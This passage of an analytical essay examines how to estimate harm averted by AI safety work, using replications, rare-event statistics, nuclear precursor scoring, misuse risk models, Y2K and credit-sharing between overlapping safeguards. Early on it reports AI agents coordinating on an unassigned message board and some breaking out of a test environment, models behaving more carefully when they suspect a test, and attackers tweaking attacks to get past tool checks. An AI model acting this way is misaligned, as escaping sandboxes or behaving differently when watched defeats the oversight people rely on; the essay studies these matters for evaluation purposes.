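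None of these comparisons shows what Waymo's safety process achieves, because they compare its cars with human drivers rather than with Waymo cars that have fewer safeguards. An AI developer would have the same problem if it compared its agent's mistakes with those of the office worker the agent replaced.

### What a re-run cannot copy

In 12 of their replications, Wang and colleagues never reproduced the incident. Seven of these involved destructive commands or cloud systems, and the published reports described the harmful command but little of the session before it. A developer with complete logs would have less trouble but would still have to rebuild every outside system the agent touched.

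The attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part, shows how hard it can be to re-run an incident. The agents first coordinated on a message board that nobody had assigned to them, and some then broke out of their test environment. Wang and colleagues could rebuild only the first stage, because the breakout depended on flaws in OpenAI's own systems that an offline test could not reproduce. In their test, 11 of the 35 agents that lacked a key they needed posted requests for it when a settings file listed a shared board, while none of 70 agents posted when the same line listed a read-only copy.

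Re-run results also vary as models change. The older or weaker models reproduced one case, a $441,000 transfer from a cryptocurrency wallet, that none of the five current models had repeated. A re-run with a current model shows whether the incident could happen today, but estimating the harm averted last year requires the model that was running then. Developers that want to make such estimates should therefore keep their old models and the exact settings they used.

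A model may also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each replication, and the models named the right incident in only 12 of the 108. These 12 reproduced about as often as the others. But a model could suspect a test without knowing which incident it came from. If it then acted more carefully, the safeguard would have less harm to prevent, and the re-run would underestimate the safeguard's effect.

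People are the hardest part of an incident to copy. In one set of re-runs, a simulated user had to approve the agent's risky actions, and no harm occurred in any model's 27 runs. The simulated user approved only what the task had asked for, whereas a busy person might approve everything. Attackers also adapt to a safeguard. With checks on what the agent's tools could do, such as lists of forbidden actions, harm occurred in 5 of 144 runs for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the researchers changed the attack or hazard slightly to get past the check, harm occurred in 30 of 69 runs.

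## What can be said about disasters too rare to count?

Trials need incidents to count, and re-runs need an incident or a near miss to start from. For the outcomes that worry developers most, such as an engineered epidemic or a cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity, there may be no incidents or near misses. A developer can then point out only that no disaster has happened, which is weaker evidence than it seems.

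### Five quiet years

Suppose disasters happen independently at an average rate of r a year. The chance of n years without one is e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves open at the usual 95% level, set that chance to 5% and solve for r. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so r is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*:

**Upper bound on the yearly rate** ≈ 3 ÷ number of years without a disaster

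Five years without a disaster give a 95% upper bound of 0.6 disasters a year. A developer whose systems caused three disasters every five years on average would still have a 5% chance of getting through five years without one. Few people would believe the rate is that high, but their reasons must come from something other than the clean record.

Low limits take a very long time to establish this way. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its example sets the limit at a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Establishing that limit from a clean record would take 30 million years without such an event. Pooling developers helps only a little. Six similar developers with five quiet years each have 30 between them, which lowers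 the bound to 0.1 a year, and many of those years come from models that are no longer used.

The same arithmetic applies to tests that a model always fails. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Two models each failed all 10 attempts and another failed all 15, and the table lists each model's success rate as below 5%. But ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, and fifteen with up to 18%. It takes about 59 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 5%.

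### How far a quiet record should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much a record without disasters should shift someone's opinion of the safety work. Suppose that effective work would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 10% to 2%. The chance of five years without a disaster is then 0.98⁵ = 0.90 if the work is effective and 0.90⁵ = 0.59 if it does nothing. The ratio of these two chances, called the *likelihood ratio*, is about 1.5, and the odds that the work is effective should be multiplied by it. Someone who initially thought the work had a 50% chance of being effective should move to 60%, and a sceptic who started at 10% should move to 15%. The first person would need 35 years without a disaster in total to reach 95%.

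A disaster would be stronger evidence. Exactly one in five years is 3.6 times as likely if the work does nothing as it is if the work is effective, so it would lower the first person's confidence that the work is effective from 50% to 22%.

This calculation allows for only two possibilities, but there is at least one more:

| Possibility | Yearly chance without the work | Yearly chance with it | Chance of five quiet years with the work |
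|---|---|---|---|
| The work removed most of the danger | 10% | 2% | 0.90 |
| The danger was real and the work did nothing | 10% | 10% | 0.59 |
| There was never much danger | 2% | 2% | 0.90 |

The cases in the first and third rows would produce the same record, so an evaluator cannot tell them apart, however many years pass without a disaster. The evaluator needs other evidence of how dangerous the systems would have been without the safety work.

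### Scoring near misses

Near misses are one source of evidence about rare disasters. The last serious damage to the core of an American commercial reactor happened at Three Mile Island in 1979. That year, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to estimate how close lesser events come to causing such damage.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two ways to score events at nuclear plants. If something has gone wrong, such as a loss of outside power, analysts use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that the event would have led to core damage, given the equipment that was still working. If safety equipment was out of order but nothing else happened, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a *precursor* if its score is at least 1 in a million.

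The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) starts from 165 event reports by plant operators. Staff screened out 141, analysed the other 24, and identified ten precursors for the year, one of which came from an inspection. In July 2024 a reactor at the South Texas plant lost outside power, shut down automatically and started its diesel generators. The chance that this would have ended in core damage was about 4 in a million. At the Susquehanna plant, an emergency generator was out of order for 96 days, which raised the chance of core damage by between 1 and 10 in a million for each of two reactors.

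The scores matter more than the count. Two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 account for about 65% of the total risk, so their average risk was roughly 67 times that of the other 72. A simple count would have given all 74 the same weight.

Hunter found no significant upward trend over the decade and takes this as a sign that the operators' risk management and the agency's oversight are effective. But the risk could also have stayed flat for other reasons, and a trend is hard to detect when two events dominate the total.

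An AI developer could score its own lapses in the same way. Suppose one of its monitors cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 10% to 2%. If the monitor fails for 96 days, the lapse adds 0.08 × 96 ÷ 365, or about 2 percentage points, to that year's risk, even if no disaster happens.

The hard part is estimating the 10% and the 2%. Nuclear analysts know which barriers stand between a power cut and core damage, and regular testing provides data on how often the generators fail to start. Nobody has comparable data on how often a bank or a DNA supplier would stop someone helped by an AI model. Precursor scores also cover only the routes to disaster that analysts have thought to include.

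### A misuse model, step by step

A *risk model* estimates each step leading to the harm, once with the safeguards and once without, so it does not need a near miss to start from. A simple version multiplies the number of blocked attempts by the chance of each later step.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out a fuller one for an AI assistant that could help novices to cause large-scale harm. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt means more than two weeks of work. The yearly risk is:

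**R** = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long people keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral is therefore the average chance of success over all attempts. The safeguards change only p(t). Someone who must spend time getting round them reaches the same chance of success later:

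**p(t + time spent on evasion), with safeguards** = **p(t), without safeguards**

The inputs come from very different kinds of evidence:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Damage per success | Expert judgement |
| How long people keep trying | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with no AI assistant | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant | Expert judgement, guided by tests of the model |
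| Harmful requests a novice makes per day | Expert judgement, guided by tests of the model |
| Time needed to get round the safeguards | Measurement by a red team |

A *red team* is a group that the developer pays to try to break the developer's safeguards. Its members try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each answer takes to get. Members keep their accounts even when the system would have banned them, and evaluators add the delay a ban would have caused. The developer then fits a curve to the results and extends it beyond what the red team did, so even the measured input is partly an extrapolation.

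Invented numbers show how the parts fit together. Suppose that there are 10 attempts a year, that the chance of success with an unprotected assistant is 0.1% times the square of the number of months spent, and that the safeguards double the time needed:

| Time the person spends | Share of attempts | Chance of success without safeguards | Chance of success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80% | 0.1% | 0.025% |
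| 4 months | 16% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 10 months | 4% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Average | | 0.74% | 0.18% |

Ten attempts a year would cause 0.074 disasters a year without the safeguards and 0.018 with them. The safeguards therefore prevent about 0.055 disasters a year, or one every 18 years, which is a prevented fraction of 75%. More than half of the risk without safeguards comes from the most persistent 4% of people who make attempts, and experts probably know least about them.

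If the experts cannot say whether there are 3 attempts a year or 30, the averted harm could be anywhere from 0.017 to 0.17 disasters a year. The fraction of disasters prevented would stay the same, because the number of attempts changes the expected number of disasters by the same factor with or without the safety work. That fraction depends on the shape of p(t). If the chance of success rose in proportion to time, doubling the time would prevent only 50% of disasters.

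Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and admit that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the danger. One is that attempts are independent, which would be false if someone published a way to get past every safeguard.

Cautious estimates suit a decision about releasing a model, but they can mislead anyone who uses the same risk model to claim averted harm. A developer that doubles its estimate of the number of attempts, to be safe, also doubles the harm it appears to have prevented. Other cautious choices lower the estimate of averted harm. Red-team members are usually more skilled than novices, so the test will tend to understate how long the safeguards delay a novice, and therefore how much harm they prevent. An evaluator therefore has to recheck whether each input raises or lowers the estimated difference between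 the risk with safeguards and the risk without them.

### Models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. The figures for a world without useful AI come mainly from past incidents, and an expert checked each model.

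Estimates of AI's effect rely on judgement. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated it for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, and the researchers also had a language model play five invented experts to produce many estimates. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the added risk was in places more than ten times the language model's. The human experts also disagreed with one another, most of all about quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their models assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, so they estimate only the harm without safeguards.

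Anterola and colleagues include a factor for how much a developer restricts access to a model. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central values, a highly capable model would add less than $1 billion of harm a year only if restrictions cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. This implies that the unrestricted model would add about $67 billion a year, so a developer that met the target could claim to avert about $66 billion a year.

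Such a claim would have little support. Anterola and colleagues describe all their parameter values as their own illustrative starting guesses, and they present the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, not as something existing safeguards achieve. For biological weapons, they judge the evidence too thin to support any figure.

### How good are the experts?

Other researchers have asked experts for the final probability directly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the figure rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing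 safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. The prevented fraction is 68% for both measures together, so it doesn't show what the AI companies' safeguards alone would achieve.

Nobody can check the 0.3% against events for a very long time, but researchers have checked some of the judgements behind such figures. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 153 novices who attempted laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. One group had the internet and the other also had AI models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, collected predictions from 77 people before the results were known:

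| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median prediction, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median prediction, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest. The virologists did worst, though they knew most about the work. The trial was small, with about five successes in one group and four in the other, so it could have missed a real benefit from AI. It also tested models from mid-2025, and later models may help more.

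Experts have also underestimated AI. Most respondents to the earlier survey expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The later group overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory. A risk model that relies on experts to translate test scores into real danger could therefore be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

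### The year-2000 problem

When a disaster does not happen, some people conclude that the warnings were exaggerated. A well-known example is the year-2000 computer problem. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Banks, airlines, power companies and governments spent years finding and fixing them. The US Commerce Department estimated the American cost at about $100 billion, and the consultancy Gartner estimated $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide.

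Very little failed on 1 January 2000. A Pentagon system that processed data from spy satellites stopped working for several hours, and some monitoring equipment at Japanese nuclear plants broke down without affecting safety. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and staff did not notice the error until May.

Critics pointed to countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea, which had spent far less on Y2K repairs and did not suffer noticeably more. This is a better argument than the quiet new year alone because it adds a comparison group. If the danger had been great and only the repairs had removed it, the countries that did little should have had serious failures.

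Defenders of the spending replied that those countries relied less on computers, which is plausible for Russia but less so for Italy or South Korea. They also replied that late starters benefited from other people's work. Companies everywhere used the same operating systems and commercial software, which the makers had already repaired, and by 1999 engineers knew which kinds of equipment rarely failed. If so, comparing the countries that did little with the big spenders understates what the repairs achieved. Spending is also a poor measure of the work done, because some companies replaced old computers that they would soon have replaced anyway and counted the cost as repairs.

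Defenders also have more direct evidence. Engineers could set the clock forward on a test copy of a system and see what broke. Many programs did break, so their failure without the repair is close to an observed fact. The tests show much less about how much harm those failures would have caused. A company might have corrected a wrong invoice within a day, but a failure in a payment system could have spread to other banks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals, which shows that simultaneous failures can spread widely. But that update stopped machines from starting, and many date errors would have been milder.

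The two sides are partly answering different questions. The comparison between countries suggests that the heaviest spenders gained little from the last part of their spending. It is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if nobody, including the software makers, had repaired anything. The most reasonable reading is that the repairs prevented many failures and that some of the spending was wasted, but there is no sound figure for the harm averted.

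### How to report such an estimate

A developer that reports averted disasters should give a range and state the assumptions behind it, so that critics can dispute each one separately. Murray and colleagues asked each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between them. They then drew thousands of random combinations from those answers to get a range for the total. In the invented misuse example, the developer could say that its safeguards averted between 0.02 and 0.17 disasters a year, compared with releasing the same model unprotected. It would add that this assumes 3 to 30 attempts a year, a chance of success that rises with the square of the time spent, and safeguards that double that time.

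A range can still be far too narrow, and the main way to find out is to score past forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is of little use for the disaster itself. After a year without one, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% scores 0.000225, but such a year would be likely if either forecast were right.

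Developers can, however, score their forecasts of the inputs to these estimates. Before each red-team exercise, they could record how long they expect the safeguards to hold. If a developer gave a 90% chance that nobody would get past a filter within a month and someone did, the forecast would get a Brier score of 0.81, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A few results like that should make outsiders doubt the developer's other estimates.

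Recording forecasts in advance also limits how far people can reinterpret a result afterwards. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters beforehand how different trial results would change their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the actual results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

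An estimate of averted harm also needs an expiry date. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use a model, after which the developer must write a new case. An estimate of averted harm should expire sooner if the developer replaces the model or someone finds a reliable way around the safeguards.

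## Who gets the credit when several safeguards overlap, and does the harm move elsewhere?

A developer that has estimated how much harm it prevented may still have to divide the total among several safeguards. It also has to ask whether the harm disappeared or moved to another company's system.

### Two filters, 990 attempts

Suppose that people make 1,000 harmful attempts, and that each would succeed if nothing stopped it. The developer has two safeguards, A and B. Each stops 90% of attempts, and they work independently, so B stops 90% of the attempts that A misses. Together they avert 990:

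| Which safeguard would stop the attempt | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Only A | 90 |
| Only B | 90 |
| Either | 810 |
| Neither | 10 |

The credit due to A depends on when an evaluator counts it. If A comes first, it cuts successful attempts from 1,000 to 100 and gets credit for 900. If A comes last, B has already cut them to 100, so A averts only 90. The *Shapley value*, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out the gains of joint work, is the average over all possible orders:

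**Credit for A** = (900 + 90) ÷ 2 = 495

A developer with no safeguards should use the 900 when deciding whether to build A, and one that already has both should use the 90 when deciding whether to drop A. But the second developer can't use the same reasoning to drop both, because removing either one alone adds 90 incidents and removing both adds 990. The 495 shouldn't guide either decision, but it is useful for dividing the total, for example when two teams compete for the same budget, because the shares add up to 990.

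If both teams count their own safeguard first, they claim a total of 1,800 averted incidents out of 1,000 attempts. Separate companies can double-count in the same way. The developer, an email provider and a bank might each claim to have prevented the same scam, and each could be correct that its own filter or fraud check would have stopped it alone.

Logs don't show how to divide credit between overlapping safeguards. If requests pass through filter A before filter B, A might log 900 blocked attempts and B 90. Reversing the order would swap those figures without changing anyone's safety.

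The example also assumes that the filters fail independently, which is often wrong. Two filters trained on similar data will tend to miss the same attacks. If B stopped the same 900 attempts as A, the two together would stop 900, and removing just one would let no more through. To measure the overlap, the developer can run both filters on the same sample of attempts, including those the first has already blocked.

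The Shapley value has a weakness too: its shares depend on what someone decides to count as a separate safeguard. If B's team installs an exact copy of B, nobody is any safer, but A's share falls from 495 to 360 because there are now three safeguards to average over. B's team gets 315 for each copy, or 630 in total.

### Causes that add up to more than 100%

Epidemiologists have the same problem with the *attributable fraction*, the share of disease that would disappear without a given cause. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate it with invented rates of head and neck cancer:

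| Cases per 100,000 people a year | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

People who smoke and drink have 12 cases. Without smoking they would have 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12, or 75%. Without drinking they would have 4, so drinking accounts for 8, or 67%. The two percentages add up to 142% because some cases need both causes, so removing either one prevents them. Similarly, if a fraud needs both a convincing email and a bank account to receive the money, a safeguard against either will stop it.

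One case can have several causes, so the sum of the shares attributed to each cause has no upper limit. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute in which critics missed this. In the 1970s, government scientists suggested that exposures at work caused as much as 40% of cancer. Critics objected that much less than 40% was left after adding up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes. Similarly, if banks already stop 80% of AI-assisted fraud, a developer's filter could still prevent more than 20% on its own, though it could add at most 20% to what the banks' checks prevent.

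Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* notes that epidemiologists disagree about whether attributable fractions may add up to more than 100%. One way to avoid such totals is to average each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be removed, as the Shapley value does. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell, 2020) did this for ten risk factors for stroke, sampling 10,000 of the roughly 3.6 million possible orders. It estimated that removing all ten would prevent 88.6% of strokes, with high blood pressure accounting for 23.0 percentage points and physical inactivity for 19.5.

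They also allowed one factor to affect another. Inactivity can raise blood pressure, and a simpler model that ignored such links gave inactivity only 16.5 points. An account ban has similar indirect effects, because it prevents later attempts that the filters would have had to handle. An evaluator who looks only at the attempt that led to the ban will give the ban too little credit.

Another option is to report the overlap separately. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* assigns disease to combinations of causes so that the shares total 100%. A developer could publish the four figures for its two filters, 90, 90, 810 and 10, and readers could then divide the credit to suit their own purposes.

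### Which safeguard stopped this attempt?

For a single case, the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the *probability of necessity*. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give it as:

**Probability of necessity** = Pr(the event would not have happened without the cause, given that both occurred)

When the cause is a safeguard, the event is the absence of harm. For the invented developer with 4 incidents instead of 10, this is the 6% chance, calculated earlier, that the process prevented an incident in any one of the 96 quiet deployments. If the process can also cause incidents, the probability could be as high as 0.10 ÷ 0.96, or about 10%, because the process might have prevented all ten incidents and caused four new ones.

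The same rates give a much higher figure for an incident at a similar developer that lacks the process. Its risk is 10% instead of 4%, a risk ratio (RR) of 2.5:

**Probability that the missing process was necessary for the incident** ≥ 1 − 1/RR = 1 − 1/2.5 = 60%

A victim can therefore blame the missing process with far more confidence than the developer can say that its process saved a particular customer.

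Courts have often treated a risk ratio above 2 as enough for legal responsibility, since the probability of causation is then above 50%. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is cautious if the two groups are otherwise comparable, but it can fail when they are not. For example, the 100 deployments elsewhere had 16 incidents and would have had 8 with the process. A lawyer who compares those 16 incidents with the developer's 4 gets a ratio of 4 and a probability of 75%. The true figure is (16 − 8) ÷ 16, or 50%, which falls short of the "more probable than not" standard.

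Experiments alone usually give a range for this probability. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows that range by using whatever is known about how the causes are connected.

Overlap makes it even harder to assign credit in single cases. Of the 990 attempts that A and B stopped, A was necessary for stopping only 90, or 9%, and B for a different 90. Either safeguard alone would have stopped the other 810, so neither was necessary for those, but the pair was. A developer may therefore be able to credit a particular customer's protection only to the two filters together.

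### How often crime moves

*Displacement* is harm that a safeguard moves to another system, place or time instead of preventing. The correction is simple:

**Net averted harm** = gross averted harm × (1 − share displaced)

If a process prevents 60 incidents on a developer's own systems and a quarter of them happen elsewhere instead, the net reduction is 45 incidents. The share that moves elsewhere can exceed 1 if the harm moves somewhere with weaker protection and grows. It can also be negative if people elsewhere benefit.

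Criminologists have studied displacement for decades because critics often claim that locks, lighting and cameras just send burglars to the next street. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, which contained 574 observations of possible side effects. They found displacement in 26% of the observations, while in 27% nearby places or other targets became safer too. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the original reduction.

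The 26% is the share of observations that showed any displacement, so it can't go into the formula as the share of harm displaced. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes the evaluations, says reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and it advises readers to treat the numbers as a general guide. About half of the more than 200 evaluations gave no way to check for displacement. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found displacement uncommon.

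These findings are some evidence that a blocked user does not always succeed elsewhere. But burglars have to travel and prefer streets they know, while someone refused by one chatbot can open another in seconds. I therefore expect more displacement between AI systems than between streets, at least among people with a definite plan. People who are only curious may not bother to switch.

Developers rarely see what happens after a refusal, but they could learn more by cooperating. If two companies compared coded versions of the phone numbers or payment details behind their banned accounts, they could count the people who appeared at one company after the other had banned them. That would show how many tried to switch, though not how many succeeded.

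### When prevention becomes delay

A blocked user can also turn to an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Its developer can't ban users, and users can remove its safeguards. So the harm that a company prevents by restricting its own model depends partly on how soon an open-weight model can do the same thing.

According to *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, the best open-weight model in October 2026 scored as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In an analysis published in May, Epoch AI put the average gap between open-weight and closed models in general capability since January 2026 at four months.

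Suppose a new closed model could enable 10 successful attacks a month, and its developer's safeguards stop them all. After 6.5 months, an equally capable open-weight model appears and the attackers switch to it. The developer has averted 65 attacks. If it claimed 10 a month indefinitely, it would report 120 after one year and 240 after two. The attacks displaced to the open-weight model would make up 46% of the claimed total after one year and 73% after two, and that share would keep rising.

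The estimate depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, which is uncertain. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten. A four-month gap would cut the estimate from 65 attacks to 40. Epoch's later figure is slightly longer, but the two organisations used different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that poor hosting of open models may make the gap look larger on private tests.

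Attackers can immediately switch to the best open model available, which is about as capable as the closed models of half a year earlier. The safeguards then prevent only the extra harm that half a year of progress would have made possible, which may be small in a field where older models are already good enough. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A company that stops its own model from doing this for a determined attacker now prevents little harm.

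But a delay can still prevent harm permanently. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before others have the same abilities without the safeguards. If defenders use the 6.5 months to fix half of the weaknesses, the open model enables 5 attacks a month instead of 10, which averts about 27 more attacks by the end of the first year. The developer and the defenders would have to share the credit for these, because the safeguards gave the defenders time to make the repairs.

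### Benefits to outsiders

A developer's safety work can reduce harm at other companies, so it can be more valuable than the developer's own records show. Competitors may copy a monitor that works, hire the engineers who built it or adopt the developer's tests, and then have fewer incidents as a result.

Displacement and copying both spoil a comparison between participants and non-participants, because each changes the record of the non-participants. Suppose that two similar groups of 100 deployments would each have had 10 incidents, and one group adopts a safety process that cuts its incidents to 4:

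| Effect on the other group | Participants' incidents | Others' incidents | Averted, by comparing the groups | Averted in both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Two incidents move there | 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Copying prevents two there | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Displacement makes the process look twice as effective as it was, and copying makes it look half as effective. In both cases a change of two incidents causes an error of four, because the comparison adds displaced incidents to the benefit when it should subtract them, and subtracts the incidents that copying prevented when it should add them. Choosing similar groups, or assigning them at random, does not remove this error. An evaluator can reduce it by also measuring a third group that the process is unlikely to reach, such as companies in a separate market, or by tracking the total for the whole industry.

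Firms in an industry also share a reputation. Barnett and King measured this among 735 American firms with chemical operations, using 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that killed or injured someone. For each accident, they calculated how far the other firms' share prices fell below expected values over five days. Before the Bhopal disaster, the average accident cost other firms with operations in the same part of the industry about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary safety programme, it cost them about 1.1%. After the programme began, the loss was negligible.

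Members and non-members gained about equally. The programme reduced the damage an accident at a member firm did to everyone else, but it did not protect members from other firms' accidents. A study comparing members with non-members would have found no benefit, even though the whole industry benefited.

This benefit was financial and doesn't show that anyone was safer. Barnett and King suggest that plant tours, advertising and quick answers after an accident reassured the public whether or not members' plants had improved. They also tested whether fading memories of Bhopal caused the change, but the time since the disaster did not explain it. They had no other industry for comparison, so something else that happened around 1990 could still be responsible.

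Shared reputation could reduce or increase harm. A firm whose reputation suffers from its rivals' accidents has a reason to help them become safer. But if a joint safety programme makes investors and the public more forgiving, it weakens one of the penalties that make firms careful. For AI, an evaluator should therefore measure incidents separately from public trust, since such a programme might improve trust without reducing incidents.

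### Work done under threat

Companies do some voluntary safety work because they fear something worse. Barnett and King explain why chemical companies had reason to fear being treated alike. The US government could not tell which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up. Insurers became reluctant to cover chemical operations, even ones that posed no danger to the public. AI developers face similar pressure, and ITPro attributed OpenAI's agreement with outside evaluators to politics.

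Suppose a developer's process averts 6 incidents, but without the threat of a law the developer would have done only enough to avert 2. The developer can correctly say that its process averted 6 incidents, but not that its goodwill did, because the threat led it to avert 4 of them. If the developer claims 6 and the legislators claim 4, their claims add up to 10, although only 6 incidents were averted. The Shapley value would give the developer 4 and the legislators 2, because the threat averts nothing unless the developer acts on it.

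For a legislator deciding whether to withdraw a bill, the important figure is the 4. The company's good record could mislead legislators into thinking that no law is needed, and withdrawing the bill could then remove the reason for much of the work. One way to estimate the effect of the threat is to compare how companies behave after a bill fails with how companies outside its scope behave. This method could understate the effect, because a company that expects another bill soon may keep up its work.

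Voluntary work can also prevent a law from passing. In the earlier example of 200 deployments, voluntary adoption averts 6 incidents, and a law that required the process everywhere would avert 14. If the voluntary programme ends any chance of such a law, and the chance would otherwise have been q, then:

**Averted harm, allowing for the lost law** = 6 − 14q

This is negative when q is above 6 ÷ 14, or about 43%. In that case the programme would have prevented 6 real incidents and still left the public worse off. This possibility is realistic because, as Barnett and King point out, an industry body can lobby more effectively than separate firms even if it does nothing for safety. But a voluntary programme may also show legislators that a practice is affordable. If they then require it of everyone, the programme deserves part of the credit for the other 8.

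The threat of lawsuits is likely to encourage some safeguards more than others. Suppose that leaving out a monitor raises the number of incidents from 10 to 18. The risk ratio is 1.8, and the monitor would have prevented 8 of the 18 incidents, or 44%. A court that requires a ratio above 2 would reject all 18 claims. Leaving out a stronger safeguard might raise the number from 10 to 25, and the same court could accept all 25 claims, although 10 of the incidents would have happened anyway. A company that installs only the stronger safeguard may therefore be responding to liability. Companies have less legal reason to install the weaker monitor, so installing it as well is better evidence of voluntary effort.

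## Can AI developers be compared by their safety programmes and incident records?

To compare AI developers as economists compared chemical companies, an evaluator needs a measure of each company's safety effort and a record of the harm its systems cause. Rough versions of both exist, but they are too incomplete to show what any developer's safety work achieved.

### Measuring safety effort

The most detailed scoring covers eight promises that companies made to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using what each had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored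 highest at 83%, Anthropic scored 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The average was 53%.

The researchers scored a "no" whenever they found no adequate public evidence, though only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything. Some "yes" scores were also weak evidence, because companies that made no audio or image models still got full marks for watermarking. For protecting model weights, the paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because eleven companies met none of the three criteria and none met all three. The other five could therefore have met at most 10 out of a possible 48, or 21%.

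The first seven companies to sign the promises scored 69% on average, and the next eight scored 45%. The first group may have done more because it signed earlier, though both groups had had over 15 months to act. Wang, Huang and colleagues suspected self-selection again, with the first group's practices already fitting the promises. They scored every company at a single date, so their data can't show whether any company changed after signing. They recommended that companies report what they did to meet each promise, partly to show how far this differed from what the companies would have done anyway.

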